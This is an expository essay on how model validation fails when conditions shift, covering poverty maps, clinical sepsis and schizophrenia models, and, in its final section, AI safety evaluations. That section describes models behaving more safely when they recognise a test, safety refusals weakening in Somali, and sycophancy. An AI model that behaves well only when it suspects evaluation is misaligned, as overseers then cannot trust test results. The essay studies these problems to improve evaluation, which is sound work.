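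The measure used to check a map matters just as much for other maps. Meta and researchers at Berkeley published a wealth index for villages in many countries. According to the World Bank's *How partial registries and data fusion can improve targeting*, this index had a correlation of about 0.84 with an asset index in rural Kenya, but about 0.40 with predicted poverty from the same survey. One reason is that poverty measures divide income or consumption among household members, while asset indices count a roof or a television as shared by the whole household.

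### Three tests in Malawi and Burkina Faso

Van der Weide, Blankespoor and colleagues (2024), in *How accurate is a poverty map based on remote sensing data?*, made two poverty maps of Malawi using the same 2010/11 household survey. The first combined the survey with the 2008 census, and the second replaced the census with satellite-derived covariates. The maps showed the same broad geography of poverty, but their estimates differed markedly for some areas. The researchers conclude that the satellite map may work well for comparing groups of areas but be less reliable for a specific small area.

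The census-based map is itself an estimate, so a disagreement doesn't show which map is wrong. The maps could also agree and both be wrong, since an error in the shared survey could affect them in the same way.

Satellite-based poverty estimates can be much less accurate in areas that the survey didn't visit. *Small Area Estimation of Poverty in Four West African Countries* (Edochie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) checked such estimates against a recent census in Burkina Faso. The correlation with census-based estimates was high in areas that the survey had visited and only moderate in the others. *Small Area Estimation of Poverty and Wealth using Geospatial Data* (Newhouse), a review of such studies, reports the same difference and attributes it to informative sampling, meaning that the areas a survey visits differ from the rest in ways the covariates don't capture. Conditional exchangeability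 then fails, and a test on held-out surveyed areas will tend to overstate accuracy in the unsurveyed ones.

The worst results come from ranking villages inside poor districts. In *Integrating Survey and Geospatial Data for Geographical Targeting*, Gualavisi and Newhouse (2025) ranked about 4,500 villages in ten poor districts of Malawi by three methods: Meta's wealth index, scores from an existing social registry, and a model fitted to an ordinary household survey and satellite data. The rank correlations with estimated village welfare ran from −0.02 to 0.2, which is close to useless. Because all the districts were poor, these methods could gain little from telling rich districts from poor ones.

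The poor results came partly from the survey data used for training, as well as from the satellite covariates. An ordinary survey interviews only a few households in each village, so its village averages are very noisy. The researchers also simulated a partial registry, which records simple indicators of poverty for every household in 450 of the villages. A model trained on these records, with publicly available satellite data as covariates, reached a rank correlation of 0.75. The comparison favours the partial registry, because the researchers took both its records and the reference from census data. Its advantage would probably be smaller if the reference were households' actual consumption.

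### When a coarse map is good enough

Defenders of these maps argue that the alternative is usually worse. *Small Area Estimation with Geospatial Data* (Merfeld, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a guide written for a United Nations working group, gives the example of Malawi's 2019 survey, which provides reliable figures for the country's 32 districts. But the survey included no households in 121 of the 420 smaller areas called traditional authorities, and 32 or fewer in half of the others. A census can fill these gaps, but many countries have only an old one. The guide calls satellite data second best to a recent census, and reports that adding them to a survey improves the precision of poverty estimates by as much as making the survey three to seven times larger.

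This is a good argument against demanding a perfect map, but it doesn't show that a map is accurate enough for every decision. For example, a hypothetical country has 1,000 villages in five equal districts. The poorest district has 120 very poor villages and each of the others has 20, for a total of 200. A map ranks the districts correctly but can't distinguish villages within them. If the government can help 200 villages and chooses the whole poorest district, it reaches 120 of the 200 very poor villages, or 60%. Choosing villages at random would reach 20%.

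The map triples the number of very poor villages reached, and 60% is within the range that Aiken and colleagues found for national programmes. But if a charity works only in the poorest district and can afford to help 50 villages, it would reach about 30 very poor ones using the map, the same number as with a lottery.

The map's benefit also depends on what officials already know. In Malawi, a map that ranked only the districts correctly would add little, because the survey already ranks them. A map could add a lot in a country with no recent survey, or for traditional authorities with few or no respondents. But the estimates are least reliable for authorities without respondents. Merfeld and colleagues acknowledge that sizeable errors can occur there, and advise against expecting accurate village estimates from a standard linear model. More flexible models can do better, but need more training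 data than a typical national survey provides.

These maps are therefore suitable for dividing a budget among broad areas and for deciding where to collect better data. Before its 2015 census, Sierra Leone planned to use such a map for the first stage of allocating social programmes, according to the World Bank. A government could also pick districts from the map, record simple facts about every household in some of their villages, and use those records to improve the ranking of the rest. Combining a partial registry with satellite data gives an estimated 60–75% of the accuracy of a full census at about a tenth of the cost, according to the World Bank article.

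The maps are much less suitable for ruling a village out. They are also a poor guide to whether poverty has recently risen or fallen, because roads and roofs change slowly. A town may look the same from above for years after a factory closes, and Merfeld and colleagues warn that satellite data may not reflect recent shocks. Algama and colleagues recommend that programmes never deny a household support on a low poverty score alone, and that they do extra outreach in areas where the model is known to fail.

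## Clinical models checked at new hospitals and in new patient groups

Hospitals eventually record what happened to most of their patients, so researchers can check a clinical model in places that already use it. Such checks have found failures for decades. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) describes an early example. Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease in 1961, and it then failed on data from elsewhere. Two recent cases, in sepsis and schizophrenia, show how much a model's original validation can mislead.

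### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software was used by 56% of American hospitals and health systems, offered a model that updated each patient's sepsis score every 15 minutes. Epic developed and validated it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

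In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at Michigan Medicine published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. It caught only 183 sepsis patients (7% of the total) whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics.

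The Michigan evaluation used a different definition of sepsis as well as a different hospital. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it used a different definition of sepsis. The drop to 0.63 therefore doesn't show how well the model would have performed at Michigan under Epic's definition.

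Later work suggests that the model's AUC depends on both where it is tested and how sepsis is defined. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, used one definition at four health systems and found that the original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the updated model in one health system using three standard definitions, and its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on the definition.

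The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the original model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients had received treatment or tests. Dutta and colleagues cite a fall in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47. The model may have been detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis.

### The updated model, hospital by hospital

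Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had already tuned it.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | Cases starting in the emergency department | AUC | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
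| Oregon | 7.1% | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The updated model did better than the original at every site. But if Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

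Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, without showing its scores to clinicians. Their results are less reassuring for subgroups than overall. The table gives AUCs under three definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3, which researchers commonly use and on which the model was trained; SEP-1, which Medicare uses to judge hospitals; and the Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses for surveillance.

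| Patients | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Admitted from the emergency department | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Admitted directly | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Admitted after an operation | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

About 68% of encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Much of the overall AUC therefore comes from separating them from patients ill enough to be admitted, just as a national poverty map can score well by separating towns from villages. The model is much worse at identifying which admitted patients have sepsis, which is what a ward doctor needs to know.

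Dutta and colleagues conclude that the updated model, unlike the original, did not get significantly worse when they used only scores from before doctors recognised sepsis. This is true for scores from before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But when they used only scores from before the first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, the updated model's AUC under the Sepsis-3 definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

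### Predicting remission in schizophrenia

The second case concerns antipsychotic drugs, which help some patients with schizophrenia much more than others. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues tried to predict which patients would be in remission after four weeks. They used data from five international trials, with 1,513 patients and 217 covariates, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of remissions and the share of non-remissions predicted correctly and is 50% for random guessing.

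| Patients used for testing | Average balanced accuracy | Results better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients used for fitting | 72% | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients in the same trial | 60% | 3 of 5 |
| Patients in a different trial | 54% | 3 of 20 |
| Patients in one trial, after fitting to the other four | 54% | 2 of 5 |

Twelve of the 18 points were lost before the models were applied to other trials. That loss was ordinary overfitting, in which the models had learned random patterns in the patients used to fit them. Only the fall from 60% to 54% might be due to differences between trials, though many readers took the result as a demonstration that models don't transport.

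In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) argue that even that fall could come from having too many covariates. They mixed patients from 18 trials and drew the training and test sets at random, so the two sets couldn't differ systematically by trial. With 33 covariates, the same kind of model averaged 58%. When they added 184 columns of random numbers, the average fell to 54%, the same as in the original study. A combination of five models, using the 33 covariates and more patients, averaged 63%, and reached 68% in three trials not used to train it.

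This shows that useless covariates would be enough to explain the failure, but not that they caused it. The 184 real covariates that Hieronymus and colleagues replaced may have contained some information, and the 33 they kept had looked promising in earlier analyses. They accept that differences between trials may also have contributed, and they describe the accuracy of their own predictions as far from clinically useful.

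*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* reports models that did transfer between patient groups. The researchers trained models separately on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis. Balanced accuracy for predicting remission was 62–69% in cross-validation and 64–66% when they applied each model to the other group. So the 2024 result doesn't rule out transporting such predictions, though nobody has yet shown a very accurate model that transports.

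Both cases became well known for their poor results, so they don't show how often an original validation misleads. A review of deep learning models for reading medical images gives a better idea. Almost all the models did worse on outside data, according to *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023).

### Why clinical models fail at new sites

Lasko and colleagues list several causes of failure. The cause determines whether reweighting on covariates can help, but they know of no experiment that measures how often each one is responsible.

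**Case mix.** A new hospital may have more of the patients for whom the model does badly. Wong and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the weaker results at Michigan and Oregon, where more sepsis began after admission and patients were more complex. If the records distinguish patients who are hard to predict from the rest, reweighting can correct the accuracy estimate, as it did with age in the earlier example, but it won't make those patients easier to predict.

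It also requires similar patients to have the same risk in both places, and this may not hold even within one hospital. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, 95% of clinical variables were significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 38% in intensive care. Some of that gap may come from different numbers of patients, since smaller samples produce fewer significant results.

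Reweighting can't correct for a change in the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied all three definitions to the same patients, so the covariates had the same distribution each time and every importance weight would be 1. An analyst who knew only the Sepsis-3 result would have wrongly estimated the same AUC under both of the other definitions. Relabeling the source patients using the target's definition would fix this, if their records contain enough detail.

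Covariates often record what local doctors did as well as how ill the patient was. Lasko and colleagues note that a powerful model can learn the significance of which machine took an X-ray or which physician ordered a test.

Reweighting can make this problem worse. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. Doctors at the first hospital order a lactate test only when they are worried, so they test 100 patients, of whom 40 have sepsis. The second hospital tests everyone. A model that uses only whether a test was ordered would give every patient at the second hospital a 40% risk, when the true rate is 5%. If an analyst reweights the first hospital's patients to match the second hospital's testing rate, all the weight goes to the 100 tested patients, and the estimated sepsis rate rises from the correct 5% to 40%.

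The developers could leave out such covariates, but Lasko and colleagues warn that this may remove much of the model's useful information. Radiologists, after all, also want to know who ordered a scan and why.

A 1997 model predicted deaths among hospital patients with pneumonia. It predicted a lower risk for those who also had asthma, because doctors sent them to intensive care sooner and they were more likely to survive. The researchers wanted to know which patients could safely stay at home, and the prediction was dangerously wrong for patients with asthma who would not get that care.

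Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% would die if left at home. If every asthma patient in the source data received intensive care, any weighting of their outcomes will still give 5%. An analyst could get closer to the 25% rate only if some similar patients had received less care and the reasons were recorded.

A model can also change the outcomes used to check it. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if doctors order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert may prompt them to do both, which helps make the alert correct by definition. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, although sepsis rates didn't change significantly after the new model was introduced. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores.

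### When the ranking holds but the probabilities don't

Suppose a model sorts patients into high and low risk, and the odds of sepsis are four times as high in the source hospital as in the target hospital. In both hospitals, the model puts 80% of patients with sepsis and 12% of those without it in the high-risk group.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients who have sepsis | 80 of 200 (40%) | 20 of 140 (14%) |
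| Low-risk patients who have sepsis | 20 of 900 (2.2%) | 5 of 885 (0.6%) |
| AUC | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In the target hospital, a predicted risk of 40% corresponds to an actual risk of 14%. The AUC doesn't change, because it depends on how scores are distributed among patients with sepsis and among those without, which is the same as before, and not on the sizes of the two groups.

This is label shift, so a hospital that knows its own sepsis rate can correct the probabilities. The odds of sepsis are a quarter as high as in the source, so the high-risk group's odds fall from 80/120 to 1/6, a probability of 14%.

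Under covariate shift, a model can remain calibrated but lose its ability to rank patients by risk. If it gives every high-risk patient a 40% probability of sepsis, and a ward admits only high-risk patients, 40% of whom have sepsis, the predicted probability is exactly right, but the AUC is 0.5 because every patient has the same score.

### External or local validation

Many researchers respond to these failures by calling for more external validation, meaning tests on patients from other places. Chekroud and colleagues advise scepticism about any predictive model not tested on an independent sample. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for sepsis, calls external validation in diverse settings essential.

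Youssef and colleagues argue that a successful external validation supports claims only about one population, in one facility, during one period, and that researchers often choose the dataset because it's available. They propose recurring local validation instead, in which each hospital tests the model on its own patients before using it and regularly afterward. They say external validation may not be necessary. They would want to know how a model for predicting readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, given how much care differs between those places.

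The sepsis results support them on the decision a single hospital has to make. Even after local tuning, the model's AUC differed across the four health systems, and each system needed a very different threshold. Wong and colleagues themselves recommend local validation. Because tuning gives each hospital its own version of the model, an external test evaluates Epic's method of building models more than the version a hospital will use.

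Small hospitals have few cases for testing a model. The two critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural ones) in the study by Dutta and colleagues had a combined 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months. If the model caught 60% of those, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way. To halve that margin, the hospitals would need about 370 cases, or roughly 20 months of data.

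Local validation also depends on local labels. If doctors at a hospital often miss sepsis and don't order cultures for those patients, the hospital's records will list them as not having sepsis. A model that misses the same patients will look accurate every time the hospital repeats the validation. A chart review by outside physicians might reveal the error, as might a comparison with a hospital that tests more widely.

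A developer needs validation results from many places to decide whether a method is worth selling, while a hospital needs results from its own site to decide whether to use it. The claim that local tests could replace external ones seems too strong, because without external results a hospital would have little basis for choosing which model to test.

### Hospitals and patient groups without usable labels

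External validation can at least give a hospital without labels a range of results from elsewhere. If the hospital were like a random draw from the same collection as the four health systems, the model would have a one in five chance of doing worse there than at any of them. But all four tuned the model on their own labelled records, which this hospital can't do, and Wong and colleagues did not test an untuned version. The original model's range of 0.65 to 0.84 may be a better guide to performance without tuning, though that model is older and weaker.

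Youssef and colleagues argue that a hospital cannot rely on results from a similar population, because no validated measure of similarity exists and two hospitals with similar patients may have very different equipment and procedures. They recommend running the model silently, recording its scores without showing them to clinicians, until the hospital has outcomes to compare them with. They argue that even a few weeks of data may be enough to tune a model, and cite one that researchers adapted to COVID-19 early in the pandemic. This is good advice if the outcomes will arrive, but it is a way of collecting labels, and it won't supply the missing diagnoses if the hospital never tests for the condition.

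Local validation is harder in rare patient groups. Dutta and colleagues had 1,397 obstetric admissions, only one of which met the Sepsis-3 definition. They report an AUC of 0.80 for this group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.78 to 0.81. The interval is narrow only because resampling repeats the same sepsis case, and it gives almost no information about how the model would rank the next obstetric patient with sepsis. Under the CDC's definition, also with one case, the AUC was 0.04.

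At that rate, a hospital would need about 130,000 obstetric admissions to estimate what share of cases the model catches, to within 10 percentage points. No single hospital could collect that many in a reasonable time, however often it repeated its local validation. Researchers would have to pool data from many hospitals and accept that the hospitals' practices differ.

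## AI safety scores when the conditions of use change

Before releasing a language model, developers test it on requests that it should refuse or handle carefully, and use the results as evidence of how it will behave with real users. The test prompts are the source, real use is the target, and the label records whether a response was harmful. Nobody reviews most real conversations, so the target has few labels. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, warns that pre-release tests don't reliably predict how risky a system will be in use.

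Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives three requirements for drawing conclusions about real use from such tests. There must be enough data to detect the failures that matter. The test inputs must represent the inputs the model will get in use. Finally, good results must generalise beyond the test items, because a model may have learned to refuse familiar wording without learning to avoid the underlying harm.

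### How much a clean test can show

Suppose a model gives no harmful responses to $n$ independent test prompts. If its true failure rate on such prompts is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Prompts, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
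|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

If only 20 of 1,000 prompts concern medication, a test with no failures bounds the overall failure rate at 0.3% but the rate for medication at about 14%. These bounds are compatible because a 14% failure rate on 2% of the prompts adds less than 0.3 percentage points to the overall rate. To bound the failure rate for medication at 1%, the tester needs 299 medication prompts with no failures. Enlarging the whole test in proportion would take about 15,000 prompts, so writing extra medication prompts is much less work.

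The tester could instead assume that the model fails as rarely on medication as on everything else, and apply the 0.3% bound to both. But a subgroup test is meant to check whether that assumption is true.

The same test can give much stronger evidence about common failures than about rare ones. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that a model with a 1% failure rate would have no failures on a test of that size only 0.5% of the time. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would have none 59% of the time. Even at that rate, a service that received a million such requests a day would have 1,000 failures a day.

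These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but testers often write many versions of one template. Suppose 1,000 prompts consist of 40 templates with 25 versions each. If the model always treats all 25 versions alike, the test contains only 40 separate trials, and the bound is 7.2% instead of 0.3%. Usually the versions are only partly alike. With $m$ versions of each template and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the effective sample size is approximately

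$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 1,000 prompts to an effective 294. (The formula describes the loss of precision. Kaur recommends a model of the correlation itself for calculating an exact bound.)

Developers' reports don't always give enough information for such calculations. The model card for Claude 2, an earlier model from the AI company Anthropic, reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card didn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Kaur points out that readers therefore can't work out the failure rate per response, the rate that matters to users.

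### Whether the test prompts resemble real ones

A bound on the failure rate for test prompts doesn't bound the failure rate in real use. If the test leaves out a kind of request, overlap fails, and finding no failures in the test is compatible with any failure rate in use, because the missing kind could make up nearly all real requests.

Kaur compared AdvBench and another common test, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of conversations. By two measures of text similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Some difference is expected, since most users aren't asking for anything harmful. Comparing the test prompts with real attempts at misuse would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

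Text similarity also can't show whether good results will generalise. Kaur recommends that developers report how consistent a model is across rewordings of the same request, and how much worse it does against kinds of attack not in the original test.

### Changing the software around the model

Users rarely deal with a model alone. They use it through a scaffold, the software that gives it instructions, tools and intermediate steps.

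Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested how much the scaffold affects the safety scores of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The questions came from four benchmarks covering social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), and whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The models answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored responses.

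| Setup | How it works | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers the question | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model can reason in steps and use simple tools | 75.1% |
| Critic | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the answers | 68.6% |

The effects of ReAct and the critic passed an equivalence test with a tolerance of two percentage points. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe responses by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). Opus 4.6 helped build the experiment's software, which might have affected its results, but the drop was still 5.6 points with Opus 4.6 excluded.

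These averages are a poor guide to any particular system. On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse with it and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. The critic's small average effect also combines a large drop on one kind of question with smaller gains on others. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions with a passage that contains the answer. It rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on bias questions where the passage doesn't give the answer, and by 4.1 points on common misconceptions. An organisation planning to use a critic to answer questions about documents would be wrong to rely on the equivalence result.

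Map-reduce did worst on multiple-choice questions. It usually passed parts of a question to the model without the answer options, and restored the options only at the end. To test whether the missing options caused the low scores, Gringras added them to every part of 200 questions about bias and misconceptions. The table gives the number of safe or correct answers.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
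|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. The new version also told the model to consider the options, so restoring them may not explain the whole recovery. Still, much of the original drop probably came from withholding information the model needed. Real users seldom supply a list of possible answers, so an organisation using map-reduce might not see the same drop. It might see a different drop if splitting a request removes another important detail, such as a user's mention of an allergy.

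### Multiple-choice and open questions

In another experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open form. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers for four of the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% |

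The format also changed which model looked best. With multiple choice, GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic, scoring 57% to Opus 4.6's 42%, but with open questions, Opus scored 75% and GPT-5.2 scored 60%.

It isn't clear how much of this is a change in behaviour, because the scoring changed along with the format. A program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key, while an AI judge scored the open ones. A model might give less sycophantic answers when the sycophantic option isn't listed, or the judge might be more lenient than the key. Gringras suggests having people rescore the open answers without knowing which system produced them. The earlier experiments with AI judges showed that a judge that works well for one system's answers can be badly wrong about another's.

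The scoring method can change a conclusion even when the responses stay the same. Gringras found that a program that searched for typical refusal phrases would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

### What the grader knows about the user

The safety of advice can depend on who receives it. Advice to skip meals for a day might be harmless for most people but dangerous for someone who takes insulin. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much a safety score depends on whether the grader knows the user's circumstances.

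The researchers collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 48 questions about health and personal finance. People with professional experience in these fields wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as income, illness and isolation. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, then scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), with or without a user profile.

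Without a user profile, the answers scored about 5, rated safe on the scale. With the profile of a highly vulnerable user, the same answers scored about 3, or somewhat unsafe. For users with low vulnerability, the scores stayed at 5 or rose slightly. For users with medium vulnerability, scores fell by about a point on health questions and hardly changed on financial ones.

The responses were identical, so the model's behaviour can't explain the difference. The judge applied a different standard, much as hospitals got different accuracy figures for one sepsis model under different definitions of sepsis. The standard that considers the user seems more relevant to harm, but Kempermann and colleagues didn't compare the judge's scores with those of doctors or financial advisers, so it's unclear whether the judge applied it correctly. It might have lowered a score because a profile sounded worrying,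 even if the advice was suitable.

A second experiment did change what the models saw, by adding one, three or five facts about the user to each question, which allowed the models to adapt their advice. For highly vulnerable users, the score from a judge with the full profile rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge with no profile.

The researchers expected the choice of facts to matter, but they found no significant difference when they compared the facts that professionals considered most relevant with those that people said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists of five shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance, so any difference would have been very hard to detect. The comparison also relied on what people said they would disclose, which may differ from what they tell a chatbot.

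### The language of the request

Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, gave four small open models from 2024 the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. Both versions used the same settings and the same standard instruction, in English, to be harmless. An AI judge classified most of the responses as refusals, harmful compliance or unclear, and Dahir labelled the 34 that it declined to classify. Each figure in the table is out of 100.

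| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |

Refusal rates fell by 40 to 93 points from English to Somali, but harmful compliance didn't rise by as much, because most of the Somali responses that weren't refusals were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language. Aya complied with 17 harmful requests in English and only 4 in Somali, even though it refused far less often in Somali. Dahir judged only 9 of the 30 compliant Somali responses to be coherent passages mainly in Somali, and all 9 came from Gemma.

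A control test with 50 harmless Somali requests supports this reading. Gemma gave a helpful answer to 32% of them, and the other three models to 2% or less. The models' poor Somali therefore explains much of the gap. These results can't show whether a more capable model would reliably refuse harmful requests in Somali or understand them and answer them well.

The refusal rate also depends on which requests the analyst counts. Gemma refused 60% of all harmful Somali requests, but 86% of those to which it gave a clear response. A developer could report either figure as the model's refusal rate in Somali.

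Larger models did better in a joint test by government AI safety institutes and similar bodies (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, including Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili, and human annotators checked an AI judge's decisions. Protection in the other languages tended to be slightly weaker than in English, but stayed within about 10–15% of it for both models. The two studies don't conflict, because they used different languages and models and measured different things. Vij and colleagues counted responses that were safe and relevant, including some that weren't refusals.

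In some languages, the models began with a warning and then gave partial harmful instructions. A grader who looked only for a warning could count such a response as safe. Vij and colleagues still consider human oversight necessary, especially for responses like these.

Their results come from a single run in each language, and most languages had few annotators. It is also hard to change only the language of a prompt. A literal translation may keep English names or mention something unfamiliar to local readers, so a model may be responding to an odd prompt as well as to a different language.

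### When a model recognises a test

Scaffolds and languages are at least visible to the tester, who can include them in the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to deal with because being a test is what separates every test from real use. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, then for a request of type $x$ and a response $y$,

$$P(y \mid x, \text{test}) \neq P(y \mid x, \text{use}).$$

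This is a failure of conditional exchangeability, so matching the test requests to real ones by topic, language or difficulty can't correct for it.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests as tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 1% of the other tests and 1% of real conversations. Its failure rate across all tests is then 0.2 × 1% = 0.2%, a fifth of its failure rate in real conversations.

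If 1,000 tests of such a model produced no failures, only the 200 unrecognised ones would be evidence about real use, so the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.5% instead of 0.3%. If the model recognised every test, the results would give no bound. The tester usually doesn't know how many tests a model has recognised, because its outputs may not show this.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make the general point that more observations of the same kind can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same observations. We would expect a clean test result both from a model that is safe everywhere and from one that is safe only when it recognises a test. A test could also overestimate the danger if a model takes more risks in a scenario that it believes is artificial.

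The problem can also be described as a lack of overlap. The response of a model with fixed weights and settings depends only on its input and random variation. If $x$ stands for the model's entire input, not just the type of request, conditional exchangeability holds automatically, because identical inputs give the same distribution of responses in a test and in use. But the test inputs may contain clues that never occur in real ones, such as an implausible company or a tool that returns overly tidy results. The tester then has no observations of the model on inputs like the real ones. A possible remedy is to make test inputs that the model can't distinguish from real ones.

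### More realistic audits

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues tried this experimentally in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (September 2026). They used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a situation and simulates the user and the tools. The model under test, called the target, responds over many turns. AI judges then score the transcript for concerning behaviour and for any sign that the target suspected a test.

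In the new method, another copy of the target suggests how to make the auditor's next message look more like real use. The auditor revises the message, and a copy of the target picks the most realistic version. To measure realism, the researchers showed a copy of the target one audit transcript and one real transcript and asked which was more realistic. A copy that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit about 50% of the time. The results come from 149 scenarios.

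| Target | Audit chosen as more realistic, before | After | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

The targets also voiced suspicion less often, though GPT-5.5 had rarely done so before. The audits were still far from 50%. The measure may also overstate how well the method works, because copies of the same model suggested the changes, chose among the revised messages and judged the final transcripts.

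The method changed the scenarios as well as their realism, so the results don't show that three of the models had been hiding bad behaviour until the tests became more realistic. The new audits were longer and more gradual, and their harmful requests were less obvious. In the original audits, for example, the harm tended to be stated openly and Sonnet 4.6 refused, but in the new ones it more often went along with harm that was part of routine work.

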